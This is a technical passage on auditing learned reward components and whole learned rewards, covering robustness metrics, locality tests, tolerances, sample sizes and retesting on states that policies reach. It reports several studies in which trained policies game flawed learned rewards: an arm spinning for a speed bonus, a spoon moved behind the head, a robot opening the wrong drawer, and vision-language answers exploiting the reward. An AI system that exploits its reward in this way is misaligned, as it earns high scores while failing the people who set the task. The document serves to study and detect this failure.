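Suppose the robot's energy component is tested with power at 2 or 6 and contact at 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally common. The outputs are −1, −3, −3 and −5, so the overall average is −3 and M is 2. With power fixed at 2, the average output is −2, and setting contact to 0 or 1 moves the output 1 above or below that average. The same happens with power fixed at 6. The score is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, while the reference function −0.5P would score 1. If contact occurs in only one state in a hundred, the energy component's score falls to about 0.34, whereas an average error would make the fault look smaller because contact is rare.

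Suter and colleagues compared five ways of learning features on images whose factors were shape, size, orientation and position. Average robustness scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.72. The method with the highest robustness came last on an older measure based on how useful each feature is for predicting each factor. One feature was in the top 18% by that measure and the top 33% by another, but in the bottom 4% for robustness. It tracked size well, but moving or rotating the object could change it considerably. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) found that most measures of this kind have weak or negative correlations with the robustness score. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) still includes the score among four core measures.

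Its main weakness for testing labels is that it ignores the size and direction of the on-target response. An energy component of −0.05P or even +0.5P would score 1. Suter and colleagues' summary measure takes the highest score across all choices of I, so a component that computed −2C would get a perfect score for capturing contact even if its label were "energy". The tester has to fix I as the factor named by the label.

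Their theory also assumes that the factors do not cause one another, but contact raises the robot's power. This matters when estimating the score from recorded data, though a tester who can set power and contact separately avoids the problem.

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) tested such scores on artificial features whose faults were known. Perfect features scored below 1 on interventional robustness because the calculation grouped factor values into ten bins, and values within a bin still differed. Interventional robustness and the other scores based on holding factors fixed stayed high when each feature mixed two factors. Binning is unnecessary in a simulator because the tester can set exact values. The high scores for mixed features are a reason to keep the full response table beside any summary score.

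### Three tests of locality

Concept bottleneck models are a close parallel to labeled reward components. They first predict named concepts in an image, such as "white tail", and then use the concept scores to choose an answer, such as a bird species. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) asked whether each concept score depends only on the relevant part of the image. They call this property locality and measured it in three ways.

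Let g_j(x) be the score for concept j in image x, between 0 and 1, and let k be the number of concepts. For both *leakage* and *intervention*, the formula is

(1/k) Σ_j max_x′ |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|.

For leakage, x′ can be any image that matches x in the region relevant to concept j, so a search algorithm can alter any pixel outside that region to do as much damage as possible. For intervention, x′ must be a real image from the dataset in which concept j has the same value as in x. Instead of searching for an edit, *Masking* blacks out one region at a time and averages the absolute changes, separately for the concept's own region and for regions relevant to other concepts.

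The researchers first used artificial images of triangles and squares, in which the shape at one position was independent of the shape at another. Every concept predictor they trained for this comparison had perfect accuracy but leakage of at least 0.4. Leakage was above 0.9 in predictors with seven layers, so changing irrelevant pixels could almost completely reverse a concept score.

The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two models. A concept embedding model gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a score, so that it can store more information. Raman and colleagues compared one with the ordinary seven-layer model on the artificial images:

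| Model | Leakage | Masking, own region | Masking, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| concept embedding | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |

The ordinary model does worse against an adversary, but when the edit is a plain black patch, it distinguishes its own region from others much better.

On bird photographs, blacking out a concept's own body part changed the ordinary model's score by 0.113, about the same as blacking out an unrelated part (0.107). Raman and colleagues also made a response table, with a row for each body part the model scored and a column for each part they masked. The diagonal entries, where the scored part was also the masked part, did not stand out from the rest. Masking the belly, for example, changed the scores for the back by 0.10. When they masked the tail, larger patches changed the tail scores more, but even the largest barely affected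 the most confident scores. The model was probably inferring the tail's color from the rest of the bird.

Each test has limitations. Leakage can come from images that no camera would produce, although the researchers also found damaging images that differed only slightly from the original. The intervention test uses real images, so it cannot detect a spurious cue if the cue and the concept always appear together in the dataset. More varied training data lowered the intervention measure, which was 0.06 on the artificial images with eight objects after training on half of the concept combinations. Masking does not need images that separate the cue from the concept, but black patches are unusual, and its averages can hide rare failures. All three tests ignore the direction of a change, and none specifies how large the change should be.

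In a simulator, the tester can search for the base state and the values of speed, progress and contact that change the energy output most at a fixed power. Limiting the search to states that the specification covers finds bad cases without using impossible images. The tester can then report the worst response beside the mean.

### An audit of concept predictors on bird images

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor et al., 2026) added controls to this kind of test. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and is the standard benchmark for concept bottleneck models. For each concept present in a photo, the researchers blurred the relevant body part and measured the drop in the concept score. They also blurred an unrelated body part and a random area. They tested a concept embedding model and a model that could use only one 33-pixel-wide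 patch of the photo for each concept score.

| Blurred area | Drop in score, small-patch model | Drop in score, concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| relevant part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

The small-patch model's scores run from −1 to 1 and the other model's from 0 to 1, so comparisons make sense only within a column. (The last two rows follow by subtraction from the differences that the researchers report.)

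The small-patch model's scores clearly drop when the relevant part is blurred, but blurring an unrelated part has about two thirds as much effect. A test that blurred only the relevant part, or compared it only with random areas, would miss this, so a tester should edit factors that could plausibly serve as substitutes. The substitute here was usually the head. Blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.755 when that part was the head, but by only 0.135 for other parts.

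This happened because every photo of a species had the same concept labels, whatever was visible in it, so a model could predict the tail's color by recognizing the species from its head. These labels matched people's annotations of the individual photos only about 82% of the time. When the researchers trained the small-patch model on the individual annotations instead, it relied less on the head, and its scores for body concepts came from near the right part 46% of the time, up from 18%.

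The concept embedding model predicted the training-style labels with 94.9% accuracy, but its concept scores hardly responded to any of the edits. Blurring the relevant part still changed its choice of species in 19.4% of cases, so the model was using the blurred area, but mostly through information that the concept scores did not reflect. A tester who watched only the final choice could have concluded that the concept scores were responding. A test of the robot should therefore measure each reward component's output directly, because a change in the robot's behavior does not show which component caused it.

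### Setting a tolerance

No learned component will match its reference function exactly, so the tester has to decide how much error is acceptable. The tester could set the limit at the point where the error would change which action is best.

Suppose the robot can brush past a shelf once at a speed of 1 or take a detour. The penalty for the contact is 10 points under the reference functions and 12 under the learned ones. If the detour penalty is 11 points under both, brushing past the shelf scores higher under the reference functions, but the detour scores higher under the learned ones. If the detour penalty is 5 or 20 points, the extra 2 points for contact don't change which option scores higher.

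*DynaCF* (2026) applies this idea to language reward models. It rewrites the preferred answer in a pair to change only surface features, such as formatting or tone, then measures again the gap between its score and the rejected answer's. It records how much the gap changed and whether the preference flipped. A drop from 5 points to 3 is the same size as a drop from 1 to −1, but only the second flips the preference.

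For a control task, the tester can list pairs of actions whose order matters and calculate the gap in value between them under the reference functions. Suppose the smallest gap is 1 point. If the total reward is wrong by at most ε at each step and the discount factor is γ, the value of an action under a given policy is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). The gap between two actions can therefore shift by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, ε must be less than 0.005 to keep this shift below 1 point.

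That limit is very strict because it assumes an error on every future step, always in the worst direction. Knowing more about the task can relax it. If only one of the two actions leads to contact, and the contact lasts at most five steps, an error of ε per step shifts the gap by at most 5ε. The tolerance is then 0.2 points, or an off-target ratio of 0.1 for energy. The measured ratio of 1.0 is ten times this tolerance.

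By the same reasoning, five steps of contact should lower the reward by 50 points, so the collision component's gain has to be within 0.02 of 1 to keep the error below 1 point. Larger components need more accurate gains to meet the same error limit.

These calculations give each component the whole tolerance, but errors in different components can add up, so in practice the tester has to divide the tolerance among them. The tester should not count on errors canceling. If the collision component were −8C, it would offset the extra contact penalty in energy, and the total reward would be right even though both labels were wrong. The errors would stop canceling as soon as the designer changed the energy weight. If the designer may triple a component's weight, its tolerance should be a third as large.

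### How many base states

Comparing each edited state with its own base state makes the measurements much more precise. Suppose power is spread evenly between 0 and 12, so the energy output has a standard deviation of about 1.7. Comparing 50 states with contact to 50 different states without it would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 for the difference in means. With 50 edited pairs, the differences in power cancel. If the change varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin would be about 0.08.

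Bootstrapping gives a margin of error without assuming that the changes follow a bell curve. The tester draws a new sample of base states from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gain and the off-target ratios. After several thousand samples, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. All edits of the same base state should stay together in each draw. If many base states come from the same run of the simulator, the tester should draw whole runs, because neighboring states are nearly identical and add little information.

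The number of states needed depends on how much the response varies. Estimating the mean response to within h takes about (1.96σ/h)² independent states, where σ is the standard deviation of the response. In the experiment by Roelofs and colleagues, deleting irrelevant road users changed MultiPath++'s error by 0.141 m on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21 m. Estimating that average to within 0.02 m would take about 420 scenes, and halving the margin would take four times as many.

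Very small samples can give absurd results. Nadaf also tested the language reward models for biases, using one to three pairs of answers for each, and divided the mean difference in score by its spread. The result was −11.92 for flattery in ArmoRM, from two pairs, and infinity for repetition, from one pair. Nadaf calls these results unstable and recommends 10 to 30 times as many examples, with bootstrap intervals.

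A response that is not statistically significant may still be large. To show that a response is negligible, the whole interval has to lie within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, three invented results for energy's response to contact would mean:

| Mean change | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 | significant, but small enough to accept |
| −0.05 | −0.60 to 0.50 | not significant, but could be too large; test more states |
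| −2.00 | −2.10 to −1.90 | too large |

The interval for the mean absolute change should also stay below the tolerance, in case positive and negative responses cancel in the signed mean. If the tester could not make an edit, the response table should have an empty cell for it rather than a zero. *DynaCF* sets the sensitivity to zero when it has no valid rewrite of an answer, which makes an untested answer look like one that passed.

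Confidence intervals for the mean give little information about rare faults. With randomness switched off, the simulator and network give the same output every time, so a single response clearly larger than those from sham edits proves that a component can respond to the wrong factor. Finding no such response in 300 independent base states does not rule out a fault, which could still affect up to about 1% of states, at 95% confidence. For n states the limit is about 3/n, and it applies only to states drawn from the same source.

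## Why a label can hold on training data and fail on states a policy reaches

Training a policy creates a new source of states, which the 3/n limit does not cover. Suppose the warehouse robot has to get past a shelf. It can brush past at a speed of 1, slow down to 0.1 and brush past, or take a detour that costs 5 points of energy. Counting only the detour and a single step of contact, the options score:

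| Option | Reference functions | Learned components |
|---|---|---|
| brush past at a speed of 1 | −10 | −12 |
| brush past at a speed of 0.1 | −10 | −3 |
| take the detour | −5 | −5 |

The detour is best under the reference functions, but the slow contact is best under the learned components. Training therefore moves the policy toward slow contacts, which the training data never contained. The collision component's gain of 1.0, measured in training states with a speed of 1, did not reveal this problem.

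The published evidence for this mechanism comes from whole learned rewards.

### How training a policy separates two features

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, describe the simplest case. The true reward depends on a feature z₁ and not on another feature z₂, but the two are highly correlated in the training data. If they are always equal there, and the true reward is z₁, then every function of the form

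R̂ = a·z₁ + (1 − a)·z₂

fits the data perfectly, whatever the value of a. Held-out data from the same source fits equally well, so it cannot reveal a either.

Reinforcement learning then optimizes the policy for high R̂, whether or not the states it reaches resemble the training data. The policy can learn the wrong behavior if it can reach states where z₁ and z₂ differ and those states score higher than the intended behavior. This can happen even when the weight on the wrong feature is small. Suppose both features stay between 0 and 1 in training and a is 0.95, so the weight on z₂ is 0.05. The intended behavior, with both features at 1, scores 1. A policy that leaves z₁ at 0 but raises z₂ to 30 scores 1.5.

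The error does no harm if the policy can't reach the states where the features no longer coincide, or if those states receive low reward, as with the gridworld reward of Michaud and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues built small grid tasks to study the problem. In one, the agent must carry a glass of water to a goal cell. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stands still. If the training examples show agents that walk straight to the goal and stop, calm water predicts success in those examples, even though an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

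Policies trained with the standard method of learning a reward from preferences earned an average true return of 12.9 over five runs of this task, with a standard deviation of 8.2. The spread is large because some runs learned the intended goal and others learned the spurious one. A method that chose more informative comparisons averaged 18.1, with a standard deviation of 2.2, although five runs give only weak statistical evidence of an improvement. In another version of the task, random obstacles sometimes stop the agent before it reaches the goal. Chen and colleagues included this version because these blockages produce examples of calm water without success, which could teach the network to distinguish the two.

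A policy may also reach states where an unrelated object triggers a component more strongly than the original cue did. For example, the warehouse robot might have a "delivered" component that reads camera images, and a green light might come on at the loading dock with every delivery. A tester could edit the light and the parcel separately and find that the component responds to the light rather than the parcel. Training might then produce a policy that parks the robot in front of a stack of green crates, because the crates fill more of the image with green than the light did. Nothing in the training data would have prompted the tester to try crates.

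### Robots that learned from preferences

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* as the first systematic study of this failure in learned rewards. They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm.

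Each task came with a hand-coded true reward. The researchers took an expert policy trained on it and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones, which gave trajectories of varying quality. For every pair of trajectories, the true reward determined which was better. A network then learned a reward r from these pairs, using the standard model in which the probability of preferring trajectory B to trajectory A is

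exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r(A) is the sum of the rewards along A. The largest training set had 52,326 pairs. That sounds like more variety than it is, because 324 trajectories are enough to make that many pairs. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

The researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three runs:

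| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| test accuracy of the learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| success of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| success of the policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| learned reward earned by the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| learned reward earned by the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

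The last two rows show that the problem was in the learned rewards. In all three tasks, the worse policy scored higher on the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. If reinforcement learning had only failed to find a good policy, the policy trained on the true reward would have scored higher on both rewards.

A fourth task, HalfCheetah, shows the other kind of failure. The policy trained on the learned reward also did badly, but under the reward learned from the largest training set, it scored only 190 points, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 816. Tien and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the training of the policy. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs, so it was easy to learn.

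Policies can also rely on spurious cues. In an experiment described in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy received four relevant inputs and eight spurious ones, and its return fell by 96% to 97% once the spurious inputs no longer predicted the best action. A poor policy is therefore a reason to test the reward, but it doesn't prove that the reward is wrong.

### Signed distance, and a spinning arm

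The Feeding reward failed because of a missing absolute value. In simplified form, let x be the distance from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward includes −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. The network learned something closer to −x:

| Position of the spoon | True term, −\|x\| | Learned term, −x |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
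| at the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the two terms agree. The learned reward correctly ranked spilling food below feeding the person, but it ranked moving the spoon toward the back of the head above both.

The fault here is that the component responds incorrectly to the factor its label names. A component labeled "distance to mouth" would have a gain of 1 for edits in front of the face and −1 for edits behind it. Off-target edits would not reveal the problem, and an on-target edit would reveal it only if the specified range included positions behind the mouth.

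In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it. The learned reward ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but it scored the spinning arm much higher than reaching the target. The training data had a slight bias toward states with both high speed and high reward, so the network learned a small bonus for speed. The arm spun fast enough for this bonus to outweigh the rest of the reward.

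Tien and colleagues based these explanations on the policies' behavior, plots of the training data, and saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues found that saliency maps can mislead, but here the behavior and the plots agree with them. A more direct test would be to copy a state and change only the spoon's position, moving it behind the head.

The researchers also removed distractor features, inputs that the true reward does not use, such as joint angles. In Reacher, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors removed. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the reward needs the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Limiting a component's inputs to its own factor can therefore stop it from responding to other factors, but cannot ensure that it responds correctly to its own.

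Removing too many of the reward network's inputs also causes failures. When the reward network for Feeding had no information about the food, the resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the information missing from the reward network.

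Itch Scratching was the hardest to repair. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact, and does not press too hard. The network's inputs contained all the information needed to detect a scratch, but adding data, enlarging the network, and removing distractors did not produce a policy that scratched. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. A label may be similarly hard for a component to learn when it names an event that depends on several conditions.

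### Better scores on the training data, worse rewards

In Feeding, increasing the number of preference pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3%. In Reacher, the same increase raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Across their experiments, Tien and colleagues found that validation accuracy predicted the resulting policy's quality poorly, with some rewards at 99.5% accuracy producing worse policies than others at 98.5%.

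They also measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, first on states from the reward's training data and then on states from the policy's training. Lower is better:

| Reward network | On the reward's training states | On states from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, error-free preferences | 0.165 | 0.130 |
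| Feeding, noisy preferences | 0.136 | 0.164 |

In both comparisons, the reward that looked better on its training states was worse on the states that mattered for the policy. A tester who chose between two versions of a component by their error on training data could likewise choose the one that is worse on those states.

The amount of policy training also matters. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* shows that in many environments, optimizing an imperfect reward beyond a critical point lowers true performance, so a policy can look fine early in training but not later. McKinney, Duan and colleagues examine failures that appear when someone reuses a learned reward to train a new policy from scratch in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They point out that earlier work mostly judged rewards by the policies trained alongside them. A component that worked for one policy may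 fail for the next because the new policy can reach different states.

### What a low training error guarantees

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low expected error on the data distribution guarantees low regret, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. But for any fixed error level above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

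A short calculation shows how both statements can be true. Let ε be the average absolute error of the learned reward on the training distribution, and suppose that every pair of state and action has a probability of at least p in that distribution. The error on any single pair is then at most ε/p, since a larger error would by itself push the average above ε. As in the calculation of the tolerance, errors can add up over all future steps, so with discount factor γ the regret of the policy that is best under the learned reward is at most

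2ε / (p(1 − γ)).

So the regret shrinks to zero as the error does. But if there are a million pairs, p is at most one in a million, and with γ = 0.99, keeping the regret below 1 point would require an average error below 0.000000005. If some pairs never occur in training, p is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

Suppose slow contacts make up one in 100,000 training states, and the collision component is wrong by 9 points in each of them. These errors add only 0.00009 points to the component's average error on the training data. But a policy that usually makes slow contact when it passes shelves will run into the 9-point error constantly.

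These worst-case results show that a harmful reward can have low error, but not that training will usually find one. Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems remain with policy regularization, which penalizes a policy for moving too far from a reference policy.

### Comparing high-scoring states

A tester can look for this kind of shift without knowing the spurious cue. The tester collects the states that a component scores highest in the training data and in the policy's behavior, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. For a penalty such as collision, the tester can compare the contacts that receive the smallest penalties. If the classifier separates the groups easily, the policy is getting its score from different kinds of states than the ones that scored highest in the training data.

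Some difference between the policy's states and the training states is normal, so the classifier's result needs a baseline. The tester can get one by training the same classifier on two groups of training states that differ in a harmless way, such as shelf layout. For the warehouse robot, the policy's contacts would all be slow and the training contacts all fast, so a classifier would easily separate them.

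Tien and colleagues ran a related check on whole rewards. They trained a classifier to distinguish 50 trajectories from the reward's training data from 50 produced by the resulting policy, and used its outputs to estimate how far apart the two groups were. In Feeding, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward network could observe the food and 45.7 when it could not. But a lower estimate did not always mean a better reward. In Reacher with the largest training set, the estimate was 7.4 with error-free preferences and 6.7 with noisy ones, although noise generally led to worse policies.

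The groups can be easy to separate even when there is no fault, because a good policy may have found a better way to do the task. A label can also be unfaithful when the groups can't be separated, since the policy may stay in states where the factor and the cue still occur together.

A classifier can also identify the wrong feature. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls tended to happen in front of a white background. The robot often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even with a book on top, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. A method that trained classifiers to distinguish failed from successful states appeared to identify the stacked book, rather than the background, as the cause of the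 failures. The experiment concerned a policy's training data, but a tester could misread a reward component in the same way. After a classifier finds a difference, the tester still has to edit the features one at a time.

Tien and colleagues subtracted the classifier's estimate from the learned reward to keep the policy near the training states, but performance got worse. The classifier was another fixed network, and its errors could also raise a policy's score.

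### Rewards that learn mostly from successes

Preference data includes poor behavior, but many recent reward models for robots learn mainly from successful demonstrations. Making progress, avoiding damage and finishing the task occur together in these demonstrations, so the data can't separate those features.

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three reward models that score videos of robots. ReWind is trained on expert demonstrations and on artificial failures made by altering them. Dopamine is a vision-language model (one that processes images and text together) further trained on estimates of task progress. GVL prompts a general model, here GPT-5, to score the frames, and has no robot training of its own.

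A training target like ReWind's can produce this confusion. For frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames, the target is t/T, so the score should rise steadily throughout the video. A network can come close to this target by recognizing how far along the robot's motion looks, whether or not it recognizes damage.

The researchers compared the models' rankings with human judgments of real robot videos. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for tool use. Guessing would give 50%. In one example, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another video, nuts spilled outside a plate while the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising.

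Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of bad behavior in the data. To test this, they added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of those videos improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. This supports their explanation, but they ran the experiment only on GVL, which had not trained on robot successes. Retraining ReWind or Dopamine with real failures would have been a stronger test.

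They also consider the objection that cameras miss signals such as force and touch, and reply that people could judge the behavior without them too. That is a fair answer for a lid hitting a bowl, but a component labeled "contact force" might still be impossible to learn from video.

In other papers from 2026, reward models detect some failures and miss others. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave a perfect score to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it there. The same model also made the opposite error, giving 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *Robometer* (2026) shows cases where a reward model's estimate of progress fell sharply after a robot dropped or spilled something. These are selected examples, and *CriticHack* (2026) found that policies trained on Robometer's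 rewards succeeded more often but also handled the wrong object more often.

The November 2026 survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* finds that reward models are still trained mostly on successes and artificial failures, and that larger versions of a model score about the same as smaller ones. It also finds that vision-language models detect a dropped object far more often than an object in the wrong place. One reward model trained on failures and recoveries was the best of its kind at detecting lost progress overall, but it still missed most cases in which the robot undid something it had already achieved.

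Because of the same gap in the data, a labeled component could measure nothing. A collision component trained only on collision-free demonstrations could fit them perfectly by outputting zero in every state.

### From a whole reward to one component

A component is a function learned from limited data, so when features are correlated it can depend on the wrong ones, just as a whole reward can. But it may have better training data. Tien and colleagues' networks had to learn a reward for each step from comparisons of whole trajectories. A component trained on a simulator's contact check has an exact target in every training state. This rules out many wrong functions, but not those that differ from the target only outside the training data, such as −10C·min(v,1).

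When components learn only from the total reward, two components can also have errors that cancel in the training states. If separate parts of the network compute the two components, those errors may no longer cancel in unfamiliar states. The total will then be wrong even if it was right throughout training.

The direction of an error also affects whether a policy will expose it. Collision penalizes slow contacts too little, which makes them attractive, so the policy will reach many states that show the error. Energy penalizes contact by an extra 2 points, which on its own makes contact less attractive. A policy that avoids contact for this reason will reach few states that show the error.

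A policy maximizes the sum of the reward components, so whether it exploits a fault in one depends on the others. Suppose that slowing down to 0.1 delays progress and so lowers the robot's reward by 3 points. Slow contact then scores −6 and the detour −5, so the best policy takes the detour and never makes contact. If the designer later halves the weight on progress, slow contact scores −4.5 and becomes the best option, so the fault in the collision component now determines how the robot behaves, even though that component has not changed.

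## Repeating the test on states the trained policy reaches

A component can have a perfect gain on the reward's training data and a poor one on the states that a policy reaches, so the tester has to measure both. The retest makes the same edits as the original test in new base states:

1. Save base states from the initial policy, from several checkpoints during training and from the final policy. Keep those from the reward's training data as a separate group.
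2. Make the same edits, in the same sizes, in every group.
3. Calculate each component's gain and off-target ratios for each group.
4. Where the groups differ in some variable, such as speed, edit that variable together with the component's own factor.
5. Repeat the test whenever someone retrains a component or the policy.

The groups of base states have to stay separate because pooling them can hide a fault. Suppose a tenth of the base states come from the final policy, where the gain is 0.1, and the rest come from the training data, where it is 1.0. The pooled gain is then 0.91.

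States from the initial policy can be tested before any training on the learned reward, when a fault is easiest to fix. Testing states from checkpoints shows when a fault began to affect the policy. It also covers states that the final policy no longer visits but that another training run might settle on.

A bad behavior in the final policy may have been there from the start, so the tester should also compare what the initial and final policies do from the same starting states. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the newly rewarded failure rate for this purpose. Yao and colleagues trained models that answer questions about images, then selected the questions on which the trained model's answer earned more reward than the original model's. The rate is the share of the trained model's answers to those questions that a stronger model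 judged to be exploiting the reward. In several experiments it was higher than the share among all answers, and they conclude that training had created new failures. But the rate can include old failures that came to score higher, because it does not require the original answer to have been good. In a simulator, the tester can instead count the starting states whose outcome changed from good to bad.

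If the policy makes random choices, both runs in such a comparison should use the same random seed. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compares how robot policies behave in normal and altered versions of the same household scene. Its checks showed that runs with identical starting states had repeatable actions only when they also shared the policy's seed.

### Editing contact and speed together

Suppose the warehouse robot can again either push past an obstacle in one step of contact or take a detour, which now carries a penalty of 4 points. The learned components still penalize pushing past at a speed of 0.1 by only 3 points, so the policy learns to push past. The reference functions penalize this by at least 10 points, which makes the detour better.

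With invented speeds for each group, the retest could give these results:

| Source of base states | Speed | Collision's gain | Energy's off-target ratio for contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward's training data | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| initial policy | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| checkpoint halfway through training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| final policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

In the final policy's states, turning contact on lowers the collision output by 1 point instead of the 10 points in the reference function. The energy fault is equally large in every group, so the original test was enough to find it.

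Speed may not be the only difference between the groups. The final policy's states might also have less light or a different type of shelf. To find out whether speed explains the lower gain, the tester takes one base state and tries every combination of the two speeds with and without contact. The collision outputs are:

| | No contact | Contact | Effect of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
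| speed 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The reference function gives an effect of −10 in both rows. The 9-point difference between the measured effects is an interaction, meaning that the effect of contact depends on speed.

Editing one variable at a time could easily miss this fault. From a training state with no contact and a speed of 1, turning contact on correctly gives −10, and lowering the speed to 0.1 instead correctly gives 0. Only the combination of contact and low speed gives a wrong output. Slowing the robot during contact would also have produced that combination, but a tester who used only the speeds of recorded contacts would never have gone below 1.

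The tester can check the explanation by editing the speed in both sets of states. Raising it to 1 in the final policy's states should bring the gain back to 1.0, and lowering it to 0.1 in the training states should reduce the gain to 0.1. If the gain stays low in the final policy's states after the speed is raised, something else is also responsible.

The number of tests needed to try every combination grows quickly. Ten variables with two values each give 1,024 combinations for every base state. The tester can start with the variables that differ most between the groups and pair each with the component's own factor.

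### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

As with the original test, the nearest published evidence comes from whole rewards, not labeled components.

Measuring the success rate reveals some failures of such rewards. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a vision-language model's scores for a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, because the model often gave high scores before the task was done. The failure in *CriticHack* is harder to notice because the policy's success rate also rose.

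The main experiment used Robometer, a reward model that scores videos of robots. It gives a single probability of success and has no labeled components. In a simulation, a robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed the task but opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the researchers counted a wrong-object failure, using the simulator's state, which Robometer did not receive.

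The initial policy had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it further on different rewards, in three to five separate runs each. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
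| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| the simulator's own measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

In the last row, training with Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than training with the simulator's measure, with a margin of error of 3.8. The starting policy and the amount of training were the same, so the task and the training method do not explain the increase.

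The reward model had looked accurate overall before training. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. On the initial policy's runs, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for successes against all failures, but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures.

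The overall figure is high because most failures were easy to recognize. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were of other kinds, which usually made little progress. Against these other failures the AUROC was 0.914. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

*RoboReward* reports that more accurate reward models trained better policies, and calls accuracy on its benchmark a meaningful proxy for real-world usefulness. The drawer experiment doesn't contradict this, since success rose. But the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often, which neither the accuracy nor the success rate showed.

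To test whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named, the researchers kept the images fixed and changed only the instruction. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, runs that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.747 against 0.602. When it was to pick up a cup, both scores fell below 0.02, so Robometer responded to the kind of task but not to the drawer. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle drawer higher when the instruction named the top one.

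According to *Robometer*, the model's training included videos paired with instructions for other tasks, with a target of zero progress. But it is easy to recognize that a video of someone folding a towel does not show a drawer opening. *CriticHack* recommends adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

### Why high-scoring failures become more common

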